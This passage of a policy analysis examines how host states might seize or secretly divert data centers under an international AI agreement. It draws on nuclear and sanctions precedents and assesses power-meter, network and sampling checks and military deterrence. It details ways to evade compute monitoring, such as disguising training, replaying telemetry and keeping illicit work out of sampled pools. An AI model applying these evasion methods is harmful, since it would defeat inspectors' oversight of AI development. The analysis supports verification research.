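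| Operator's home | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | negligible | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The figures for China include Chinese companies' projects at home and are probably too low, since information about Chinese data centers is scarce. The data mix finished sites with planned ones and end in the third quarter of 2024, so they miss the May 2025 agreements under which American companies would build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

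Even so, American companies run about half of the recorded investment outside the United States. Under international law, the host can claim authority over such a site because it is on the host's territory, and Washington can because the operator is an American company. Richardson and colleagues stress that neither claim amounts to control, which depends on who can enforce their claim and whether the company cooperates. In an open seizure, the host can enforce its claim at the site, while Washington can order the company to revoke credentials, call its engineers home and stop sending parts. A foreign operator therefore makes a seizure slower and more expensive but cannot prevent the host from entering the building.

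A host may also be able to pressure the United States without seizing a data center. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on sites abroad, the host states would gain leverage in a diplomatic dispute. The United States would find it hard to end that dependence because moving the sites would cost so much.

### North Korea expels the inspectors, 2002

North Korea is the closest precedent for a host that openly breaks monitoring. From 1994, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency lived beside the nuclear complex at Yongbyon to confirm that a small reactor, a fuel factory and a plant for extracting plutonium stayed shut. They put seals and cameras on the equipment and on a pool holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods.

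The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes almost day by day how this ended. On December 12, 2002, North Korea wrote that it was lifting the freeze and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. The agency proposed talks instead. On December 21, North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor. They cut the seals at the fuel pool the next day and had reached the fuel factory and the plutonium plant by December 24. The government ordered the inspectors out on December 27. They took the cut seals with them, and the last two inspectors were due to leave on December 31, nineteen days after the first letter.

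The response was slow, even though nobody could have missed what North Korea had done. The IAEA's board passed a resolution on January 6 and referred the matter to the UN Security Council on February 12, according to the agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The Council "expressed its 'concern'" on April 9. By North Korea's account, its engineers began extracting plutonium in mid-January, restarted the reactor in February, and finished with the fuel rods at the end of June, which means the extraction was about half done when the Council made its statement.

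The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which should have given other states time to respond. North Korea announced that its withdrawal took effect on January 11, 2003, relying on a notice it had given in 1993 and then suspended. The treaty's members never agreed on whether this was valid. North Korean staff had already cut the first seals three weeks before the announced withdrawal date.

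Once the inspectors had gone, outsiders could not tell how far the work had progressed. The Congressional Research Service (2004) recounts that North Korean officials said in April 2003 that they had already reprocessed all the rods, and that few people believed them. Outsiders got their first good look in January 2004, when the government invited an unofficial American delegation that included Hecker, a nuclear scientist from Los Alamos. In his testimony to the US Senate, *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, Hecker (2004) described seeing the reactor running and was satisfied that the pool was empty. His hosts showed him a jar that they said contained 200 grams of plutonium metal, but he could not confirm that the plutonium plant had operated in the first half of 2003.

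Hecker also saw a larger reactor that nobody had maintained since work on it stopped in 1994, when it was supposedly within a year of completion. A decade later, its concrete had cracked and its steel had corroded. The small reactor, however, was running again about two months after the freeze ended. A declared data center that kept running permitted AI models would be in far better condition than either reactor, so its host could restart prohibited work sooner.

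North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Inspectors returned in July 2007, confirmed that five facilities had shut down and put seals back on. They had to remove the seals at the plutonium plant in September 2008, and they left the country again in April 2009. Other states regained access to the site for less than two years and never recovered the plutonium from the fuel rods, which one estimate that Hecker cites put at 25 to 30 kilograms.

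### Russia keeps the leased aircraft, 2022

Unlike North Korea, which already owned its reactor, Russia kept planes that belonged to others. It only had to pass a law to do so, because its airlines already had the planes.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were flying hundreds of Airbus and Boeing jets, and foreign leasing companies owned more than two-fifths of them. The lessors ended the leases and asked for their aircraft back. On March 10, Russia banned the export of aircraft. The High Court in London ruled on 147 of these planes in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025). The planes and 16 spare engines were insured for more than $4.5 billion. The insurers disagreed over whether the airlines had kept the planes for commercial reasons or the state had taken them. The judge found that the lessors lost the planes because of the export ban, on the day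 Russia imposed it.

Few of the leased aircraft came back. Dubai Aerospace Enterprise, one of the lessors, claimed for 22 aircraft and had recovered three of them, according to the full judgment of the High Court. The London barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025) noted that most of the planes in the case were still in Russia and carrying passengers in June 2025. Lessors have had more success recovering money than aircraft, though it has been slow. In June 2026, Aeroflot still planned insurance settlements worth about $100 million for its last six foreign aircraft, according to Interfax's *Урегулирование по шести оставшимся у "Аэрофлота" иностранным самолетам оценили в $100 млн* (2026). Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* describes another court case, over policies that the airlines themselves had arranged.

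The aircraft also show how long complicated machines can run without their makers' support. Boeing and Airbus stopped delivering parts soon after the invasion, and some experts predicted that Russian commercial aviation would last no more than two weeks. The planes were still flying nine months later, according to DW's *Sanctions* (2022). After a year, Russian airlines were operating 467 Airbus and Boeing jets, down from 544 before, according to figures in Philip (2023), *Russian airlines are flying high despite sanctions*. The airlines took components from older planes and bought others through friendly countries. The Moscow Times' *Russian airlines import US$1.2bn worth of Western parts despite sanctions* (2023) cited a Reuters tally of customs data, which found that $1.2 billion of parts reached the airlines in about a year.

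The strain eventually showed. In June 2026, the newspaper Kommersant counted 130 idle aircraft at the largest Russian airlines, or 19.3 percent of their fleets, and attributed this mainly to prolonged maintenance (*Великий почин*, 2026). Up to 10 percent is normal in high season, according to Radio Svoboda's *У российских авиакомпаний этим летом простаивает почти 20% парка*. The count includes all of the airlines' planes, not just the leased ones.

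Russia's experience with Western jets suggests that a seized site would not soon stop working, although data centers differ from airliners and a large training run probably needs scarcer skills than an airline's workshops do. If a host lost the use of 14 percent of its chips at once, the share of Western jets that Russia lost in a year, a 58-day training run would take about 67 days. With 19.3 percent of the chips idle, it would take 72. A breakout at a large site takes months at most, which is too short for sanctions on parts and support, since they work over years.

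### The Dutch government and Nexperia, 2025

In 2025, the Netherlands took control of the chipmaker Nexperia without seizing its equipment. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, and makes simple chips for cars and electronics. On September 30, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to gain the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. The ministry cited serious management failings and a risk that Europe would lose Nexperia's technology and production. In early October, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, in a separate case. Production continued and the state did not take ownership, so the minister's measure falls somewhere between regulation and seizure.

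The company and the Chinese government knew of the order at once, and the public learned of it on October 12. By then China had retaliated. On October 4, it barred Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting its products. The ban was powerful because most of the chips Nexperia makes in Europe go to China for packaging before customers can use them. Within weeks, carmakers were warning of shortages, and Honda stopped work at a plant in Mexico. The Chinese unit told its staff that they did not have to follow orders from the Netherlands, and the Dutch headquarters stopped sending it silicon wafers.

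China began allowing some exports again in early November. On November 19, fifty days after issuing the order, Karremans suspended it. The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control, and the two halves of the company remained in dispute. The minister's legal authority over the headquarters had not been enough to give him control of a factory in Dongguan.

Retaliation worked quickly here because Nexperia's business depends on a constant flow of goods through China. A host that seized a data center would face similar threats against its wider economy. The seized site would be much less exposed, since the host would already have the chips and would need mainly electricity, which it probably generates at home.

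### Chipmaking machines with an off switch

Another way to protect equipment from seizure is to disable it. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML and its largest customer, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, had ways to disable ASML's most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. These machines print the finest circuits on chips, and only ASML makes them. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, American officials had raised the danger of an invasion with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts, and ASML assured the Dutch government that it could shut the machines down remotely. Nobody has used this ability in a real seizure, so the report gives no evidence on how fast it would work or whether an invader could get the machines running again.

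TSMC may not need a switch to disable its factories in an invasion. Its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis. A data center needs far less from its suppliers once its owner has installed the chips, so losing them would disrupt it much more slowly.

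A remote off switch works only if the command reaches the machine, so an occupier who expects it can try to cut the connection first. A licensed chip stops unless someone renews its permission, so cutting the connection does not help the occupier. Most AI chips in use today have neither form of protection. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches and should not contain any, so the owner of a seized data center that uses them has no command to send.

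## Quiet diversion inside a declared data center

A host can cheat while inspectors are still present, which avoids the alarm that expelling them would raise. It can either run prohibited work on chips that remain in the declared data center or secretly remove chips and use them elsewhere, perhaps leaving broken or weaker ones in the racks so that the chip count still matches.

Stealing chips is a slow route to a large training run, since even 10,000 stolen H100s would need 19 months to match the largest runs of 2025. The host would also have to smuggle out about 1,250 eight-chip servers and find a building with enough power for them. Small thefts matter more for running existing models than for training. If the host misuses the chips where they are, it doesn't have to move them or find a second building, and it can stop before an inspection.

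### Guarding the chips

Inspectors could use existing methods to guard against the removal of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips, compare the identifiers of a random sample with the register, and install their own cameras. Everything that enters or leaves the building would pass through a few gates that both sides monitor, an arrangement with a precedent in the START nuclear arms treaty.

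Between visits, the inspectors depend on cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's, which inspectors check on site. It also suggests visiting facilities during construction, as the IAEA does, because cameras can't monitor a hidden room that inspectors have not found.

A substitute chip with the right label could pass a count. Inspectors can make this harder by requesting an attestation from the chip, although a host that had extracted the chip's secret key could forge one. Removal looks like the easiest form of diversion to catch, provided that inspectors have regular access. But neither a count nor a camera can show whether a rack is training a banned model or answering customers' questions.

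### Recognizing training from power use

Training leaves a physical trace in power use. In a large run, the chips compute together, then exchange results, and their power use falls during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second. In inference, requests arrive and finish at irregular times, so power use has no steady rhythm.

Ansari reports that programs have recognized AI training from data such as power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. This figure comes from settings where nobody was trying to disguise the work. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that researchers had not systematically tested deliberate evasion. Three studies tested it over the following months.

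*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) used the readings a chip reports about itself, such as its power use and temperature, to detect training. The data covered 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, as well as 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated to machine learning. Accuracy averaged 98.2 percent across twenty kinds of disguise but fell to 42.6 percent for the hardest one. Instead of disguising the training, a host could more simply replace the readings with a recording of permitted work, because its own software collects them.

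Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then tested four ways of disguising training, preparing the program for each with examples of the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three disguises and between 48 and 88 percent under the fourth. An extra rule that looked for a brief dip in power when the model's settings change raised the result for the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

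These results come from a single chip. A site with 100,000 chips might need 100,000 sensors. If the program wrongly flagged even 1 percent of compliant chips, inspectors would face 1,000 false alarms at any moment. They could use flags to decide where to look more closely, but not as proof of a violation.

A single meter on the site's power supply would be much cheaper. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that takes at least two readings a second. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, and gave false alarms in 1 percent of the five-minute windows that contained no training. At that rate, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day.

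They also tried eight disguises. The best one hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute windows. With a full day of data, the method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs and raised a false alarm on only 0.1 percent of honest days. That is about one false alarm every three years at a single site, or one every ten days across a hundred sites. The disguise did not slow the chips, but in small experiments training needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. If the same penalty applied to a 58-day run, it would take 112 to 213 days.

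Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data center and used a simulated one, in which the training run accounted for 90 percent of peak AI power. A host that used only a fifth of its chips for prohibited training would produce a fainter signal. Their meter detects a rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it.

### Watching and limiting the network

Inspectors could also monitor the data that the chips exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every link between a data center and the outside world and record a short digital fingerprint of the data that passes through. This could help catch a host that sends out a finished model, but it does not directly prevent secret training inside, and a host could run the model in the same building without sending it out.

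Devices between the servers would reveal more. But according to Baker and colleagues, a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so inspectors could keep only random samples. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared.

Inspectors could restrict the traffic instead of interpreting it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry the text that goes into and out of a chatbot, but not the updates that chips exchange when they train one model together. At the speeds assumed earlier, 128 H100s working alone would need 124 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but they would pass the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ in about three months.

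Experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support the idea that bandwidth limits can hinder training while allowing inference. In 2026, the company Amodo built a prototype that applies these limits to small groups of chips within a rack. But the limits would have to be very strict, because projects such as Covenant-72B already compress training updates enough to train over ordinary internet connections. Better compression would require still lower limits. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that strict limits would also hinder permitted work with images and video.

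### Accounting for every chip-hour

Chips could report their own work in attestations. Baker and colleagues think this would eventually give inspectors the most detailed picture, but doubt current chips are secure enough for inspectors to rely on the reports. Another approach is to check the host's declarations by repeating some of the work.

Inspectors would randomly choose two consecutive saved copies of a partly trained model, load the earlier one onto computers that both sides trust, and repeat the declared training steps. The result should closely match the later copy, but it may not match exactly because AI hardware introduces small random differences. Inspectors also need tests to rule out records constructed to pass this one. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) adds that operators should commit to their records in advance, so that they cannot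 change them after learning which parts the inspectors chose. Inspectors would then repeat the work on several different trusted machines.

This gives the checking computers access to code and models that a government may count among its most sensitive secrets. Both sides would have to be sure that nothing leaks from those computers. Scher and Thiergart call such a shared facility "a tall order."

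Inspectors can confirm that declared work took place by rerunning it, but to detect work that the host left out, they need what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. They add up the hours the chips were active and subtract the hours the declared work should have taken. A large remainder suggests that the chips were also doing undeclared work.

Inspectors may find it hard to know how long the declared work should have taken, because an AI chip can run at anywhere from less than 1 percent to around 90 percent of its peak speed, depending on the task and the software. If inspectors accept that a declared job runs at 40 percent of peak, but the host's engineers have secretly reached 50 percent, the job needs only four-fifths of the hours the host reports. At a site with 100,000 H100s, this frees the equivalent of 20,000 chips, enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days.

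Inspectors could guard against this by assuming that every operator is highly efficient, but honest operators who were less efficient would then seem to have hours unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues suggest helping those operators improve their software, and using power measurements to detect a host's undeclared efficiency gains.

### How many checks are enough

No inspector can repeat all the work of a large data center, so inspectors have to check samples. Suppose they divide the work into many small units, such as one server's work for one hour, and 1 percent of the units are illicit. The chance that 300 randomly chosen units are all legitimate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one illicit unit. Similarly, if 1 percent of the chips on the register are missing, inspectors who look for 300 chips at random have about a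 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is gone.

The result holds only if the checks are unpredictable, the illicit units are among those inspectors can choose, and inspectors recognize an illicit unit when they check one.

| Situation, with 300 checks and 1% of all work illicit | Chance of catching at least one illicit unit |
|---|---|
| Random checks, all work in the pool | 95% |
| Host knows half of the checks in advance and avoids them | 78% |
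| Inspectors recognize an illicit unit only half the time | 78% |
| Host keeps nine-tenths of the illicit work out of the pool | 26% |
| Host knows all the checks in advance, or keeps all illicit work out of the pool | 0% |

More checks can make up for some of these problems. When the host keeps nine-tenths of the illicit work out of the pool, about 3,000 checks restore the 95 percent chance. But no number of checks helps if the host chooses what goes into the pool and leaves out all of the illicit work.

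A host that wants a frontier model also has to divert much more than 1 percent of a site. If it diverted 20 percent and all of that work were in the pool, 14 random checks would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of catching it. Making sure that the pool is complete is therefore a much bigger problem than doing enough checks, and for that inspectors still need to measure the chips' total activity by means that the host does not control.

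### Diversion as a head start

Diversion is arguably the most dangerous way for consolidation to fail. The host controls the building, the staff and the power supply, so it can decide who works the night shift and when a meter needs repair. Prohibited work can continue for months while the site passes inspections, and the inspectors' reports may reassure other governments enough that they make no preparations of their own.

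Diversion can also shorten the warning that other states get from a later seizure. Suppose the host with 100,000 H100s secretly uses a fifth of them for a 290-day run, and inspectors discover this on day 145, when the run is half finished. The host can then expel them and finish the run on the whole site in 29 days. Had it expelled them at the start, other states would have had 58 days. Every five days of undetected diversion at this rate shortens their time to respond by one day.

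The host may gain more time after the first alarm, because an unusual meter reading has innocent explanations. Baker and colleagues list several steps inspectors could take when evidence is unclear, such as asking for clarification, investigating further or demanding a temporary pause. Each step takes time, and the host can keep training while inspectors seek clarification or investigate.

### Deceiving several layers at once

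Supporters of layered monitoring reply that the host would have to evade several kinds of monitoring throughout those months. If three independent methods each have a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, at least one will detect it 87.5 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers, any of which could in principle verify compliance on its own once fully developed. The layers are security features on the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

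The layers that rely on people would be the quickest to set up, since they require no new technology. A large AI project also gives inspectors many people to talk to. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If every employee regularly visits the inspectors' office, the host cannot tell which of them reported something. But a government could restrict its secret project to a small, vetted group under surveillance. Fewer people will also need to know about such a project as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

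The three-method calculation also assumes that the methods fail independently, which is doubtful in a building the host controls. A hidden room with its own generator could defeat the cameras, the chip count and the power meter together. All three depend on inspectors being free to search the building. Staff reports and foreign intelligence depend much less on that freedom, so they add more protection than another sensor in the same rack.

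A host can also choose the form of diversion that inspectors are least able to detect. Baker and colleagues point out that a monitoring system is therefore about as strong as its weakest part. Excellent protection against chip removal does not help if the host can misuse the chips in place.

Researchers disagree about how far off adequate monitoring is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors, cameras, sensors, on-chip mechanisms and reruns of work to be enough together for declared sites. If doubts remain, they write, cutting power to the whole site is a reliable last resort. This works if the host agrees, but a cheating host may refuse, and the problem then becomes open seizure.

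Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. The 2026 experiments are part of that progress, but they involved single chips and simulations, not a full data center whose operator was trying to cheat.

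Scher and Thiergart suggest that monitoring should aim to make a prohibited training run take at least a hundred times as long. The best way of disguising training from Kimpson and colleagues' power meter made the training two to four times as expensive, far short of that goal. Strict limits on traffic between groups of 128 chips would meet it, unless someone found a way to train despite them.

### Iraq's safeguarded reactor fuel, 1990–91

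In 1990, Iraq planned to divert nuclear material that international inspectors were already monitoring. The material was highly enriched uranium in the fuel of two research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied. After invading Kuwait that August, the Iraqi government began a crash program to extract the uranium and build a bomb by April 1991, according to the IAEA's later account to the UN Security Council.

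The agency's inspectors visited Tuwaitha in November 1990 and correctly found all the fuel in place. Iraq had not yet diverted any. Its engineers were preparing the equipment to process the fuel, and that work removed nothing from the inventory. Inspectors came only about every six months, so Iraq could hope to take the fuel after one visit and extract the uranium before the next.

Air raids in January 1991 stopped the project. Iraq had not finished designing a bomb, so it would probably have missed its April deadline anyway. The IAEA accounted for the fuel after the war and had removed all of it from the country by February 1994. The agency learned of the plan only in August 1995, when Iraq disclosed it after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the country's weapons programs.

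Iraq's plan did not have to get past several layers of monitoring. The inspectors mainly checked whether the declared material was still there, and they did not visit other buildings at Tuwaitha where Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment. In 1997, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access at short notice in states that accept it.

A host planning to divert AI chips could likewise prepare its code and data without touching anything inspectors count, then start work as soon as they left. Once Iraq had dissolved the fuel, the next inspection would have found it missing, but chips stay in their racks and look no different after a prohibited run. Inspectors who come every six months would therefore need records of what the chips did in between.

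## Military strikes on data centers, as an attack and as a remedy

An outside power may bomb a lawful data center to hurt its owner or the country that relies on it. This does not start a breakout, because it destroys computing power without freeing any for prohibited use. Iran attacked lawful data centers in the Gulf in 2026. Parties to an agreement may also bomb a data center that its host has seized, to stop a prohibited training run. Nobody is known to have done this, so claims about how well it would work rest on the damage from Iran's attacks and on past attacks against nuclear sites.

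### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone came down near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon at first mentioned only falling "objects" that had started a fire at one site in the Emirates, and blamed drones a day later, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power supply, and in places the water used against fires did further damage, according to the company's account quoted in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

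Banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf had trouble for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Most of Amazon's customers got their services running again by restoring backups or copying surviving data to other regions. In mid-September, however, Amazon announced that it could not restore one of its three zones in the Emirates, each made up of one or more data centers with their own power supply (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its Bahrain region, with damage in several zones, was effectively offline. The company was replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening.

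Iran kept attacking during those six months, so they do not show how long a site takes to repair after a single raid. Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March. Another strike damaged Amazon's operations there around the start of April, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had "attacked and destroyed" the site's central infrastructure with missiles, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on Amazon's status page. Amazon also had little reason to hurry new servers into buildings that Iran might hit again.

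The Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. In an April video, they also threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate, OpenAI's $30 billion AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). They said they would strike if the United States carried out its threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants, so Iran was threatening an AI data center to deter attacks on infrastructure unrelated to AI.

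Consolidation would make lawful computing more vulnerable to this kind of attack. Amazon's customers recovered because Amazon had working data centers elsewhere, and an agreement that merged sites would leave fewer of them. A dishonest owner could also use an attack to hide chips by removing some and reporting them as destroyed, since inspectors can't easily count chips in a burned-out hall. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this by counting broken chips as working until the coalition's technical body certifies their destruction.

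### What a strike breaks, and for how long

An AI data center depends on power and cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. Electricity arrives through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and then passes through switches and backup batteries to the servers. Pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry the heat away. Chips that lose their cooling have to shut down within minutes. An attacker can therefore stop a site without hitting any chips. The Gulf strikes suggest that fairly small weapons are enough, since a drone that missed the Bahrain building still damaged the infrastructure.

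A determined host could replace or work around the parts of a data center that are easiest to break, such as its transformers. In recent years buyers have often waited two years or more for a large new transformer, but a government in a hurry could take one from a factory or a power station. It could also bring in generators, as the AI company xAI did when it ran its first data center in Memphis partly on portable gas turbines while waiting for a larger grid connection. Chips are harder to replace, at least for a host that cannot make its own, because the coalition would control the sale of new ones. Destroying the server halls would therefore remove computing power for much longer than a strike on the substation.

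Suppose a host seizes 100,000 H100s for the 58-day run described earlier, and a strike on day 20 wrecks the power supply and half the chips. The remaining work would have taken the full site 38 days, but will take the surviving 50,000 chips 76 days. If the host first needs two months to restore power or move the chips, the run ends about 156 days after the seizure instead of 58. The other states gain more than three months, but they still have to act in that time, possibly by striking again.

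Amazon's experience suggests longer delays, since parts of its Gulf operation were still down after three times the length of the 58-day run. But a commercial company can serve its customers from another continent and wait for the war to end. A host in the middle of a breakout would accept expenses and risks that Amazon would not.

### The threat of sabotage as a deterrent

A threat to disable a site may work without anyone carrying it out. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build a general theory on this idea. They argue that a state that sees a rival close to building superintelligence will fear for its survival and sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary with missiles. Since every major power can expect this, none gains by racing ahead. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine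 of mutual assured destruction. Unlike that doctrine, which threatens revenge after an attack, MAIM threatens to break the project before its owner can use it.

MAIM needs no treaty, and its proponents think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended it against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Scher and colleagues use similar reasoning when they argue that, under an agreement, consolidation deters a breakout.

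The threat of a strike can deter cheating even if the strike is not certain. In Aarne and Petrie's first example, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 74 percent, so a host otherwise sure to win would be deterred by a chance of more than 26 percent that others would destroy the site in time. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, that threshold rises to 44 percent. The model treats being bombed as no worse than losing the race, so the real thresholds are probably lower. Deterrence depends on the host's own estimate of the chance of a strike, which will be low if the host doubts that others are willing to carry one out.

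Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, roughly estimates the odds that MAIM would work if the United States were racing ahead and China were trying to stop it. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built artificial superintelligence (ASI). If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The estimates are one analyst's judgments about a world without an agreement, but they show how quickly a deterrent weakens when it depends on several uncertain steps. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is also doubtful.

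### Article XII: permission to strike

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement explicitly allows the use of force, which most arms control treaties do not mention. They include it because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows the rules. Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" against a state, member or not, if credible evidence shows that the state is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement or is about to. The permitted actions include hacking, seizing chips, and destroying hardware by military force.

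The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first. The attacking state must publish its targets, its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, but its consensus rule would probably let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

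For a large site, a government would have to consider the last resort almost at once. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. A 58-day run leaves ample time for those steps, but not for sanctions. With 300,000 chips, the run takes 19 days, and a government that spent the first week on complaints and replies would have 12 days left to decide whether to go to war.

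A state can also leave the agreement lawfully, but it would not get to keep the chips. It must give 12 months' notice and hand over or destroy every cluster above the 16-chip limit during that time. Article XII still applies to it afterwards. A host that wants to keep its chips therefore has to break the agreement, and other states would then be relying on a promise not to retaliate from a state that had just broken its commitments.

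### Noticing the violation in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard it is to see what a rival is doing. Without inspectors, states would have to judge a secret project from satellites and spies. Delaney adds that there is no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, so a country could expand its data centers and training runs gradually and never give its rivals a clear reason to act. He also replies to this objection that vague threats can deter too. NATO has never published exactly what would make it shoot down a Russian jet, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if it faced no such risk.

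An agreement helps here because it defines violations in advance. Expelling inspectors would be a clear violation, and so would a training run above 10²⁴ operations, if someone can measure it. But Article XII requires evidence that the host is working toward superintelligence, and expelling the inspectors removes the people best placed to provide that evidence. The host could claim it seized the site for weather forecasting or its hospitals. Other states would know about the seizure on the first day but might spend weeks arguing over its purpose.

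Strikes are a worse remedy for diversion, because the evidence may be an odd meter reading and a tip from an employee. If the suspicion is wrong, the attackers will have bombed a data center that was operating lawfully.

### Reaching the target

Delaney observes that AI computing is currently very centralized and fairly easy to sabotage. Declared data centers would be even easier to sabotage, because the attackers would have the addresses, floor plans and chip counts from the inspectors' files. A host planning a breakout could prepare by putting air defenses around the site, using several smaller sites or building underground.

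After Iran's strikes, the United Arab Emirates began to consider underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Rock protects servers against drones and most bombs. But 100,000 H100-equivalents give off more than 100 megawatts of heat, which has to reach the surface, and the electricity has to come in. An attacker that could not reach the chips could still target the cooling equipment and power lines.

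Hacking is a less violent alternative. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malicious program that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. A hacked site might produce a faulty model without its operators noticing, and Delaney suggests that even a false claim of tampering could make a government distrust its own AI. But a host that has just seized a data center will probably disconnect it from outside networks, which would make it harder to hack.

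*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable and could end in nuclear escalation. Delaney therefore advises anyone who favors MAIM to keep AI projects below the highest level of security, so that rivals can see into them and hack them instead of bombing them. But weaker security would also make models easier to steal, and an agreement should prevent such theft.

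He recommends building data centers in remote places, away from military and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and look less like the start of a general war. Scher and colleagues do not require remote sites. One drawback of such sites is that inspectors take longer to reach them.

### Attacking a nuclear-armed host

The most doubtful part of the deterrence argument is that a state would be willing to attack a nuclear power. Of the host countries, the United States and China could break out fastest, and both could respond to an air raid with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Nobody attacked Yongbyon after North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, although the site's location was known and the work there took months. North Korea could have retaliated by shelling Seoul.

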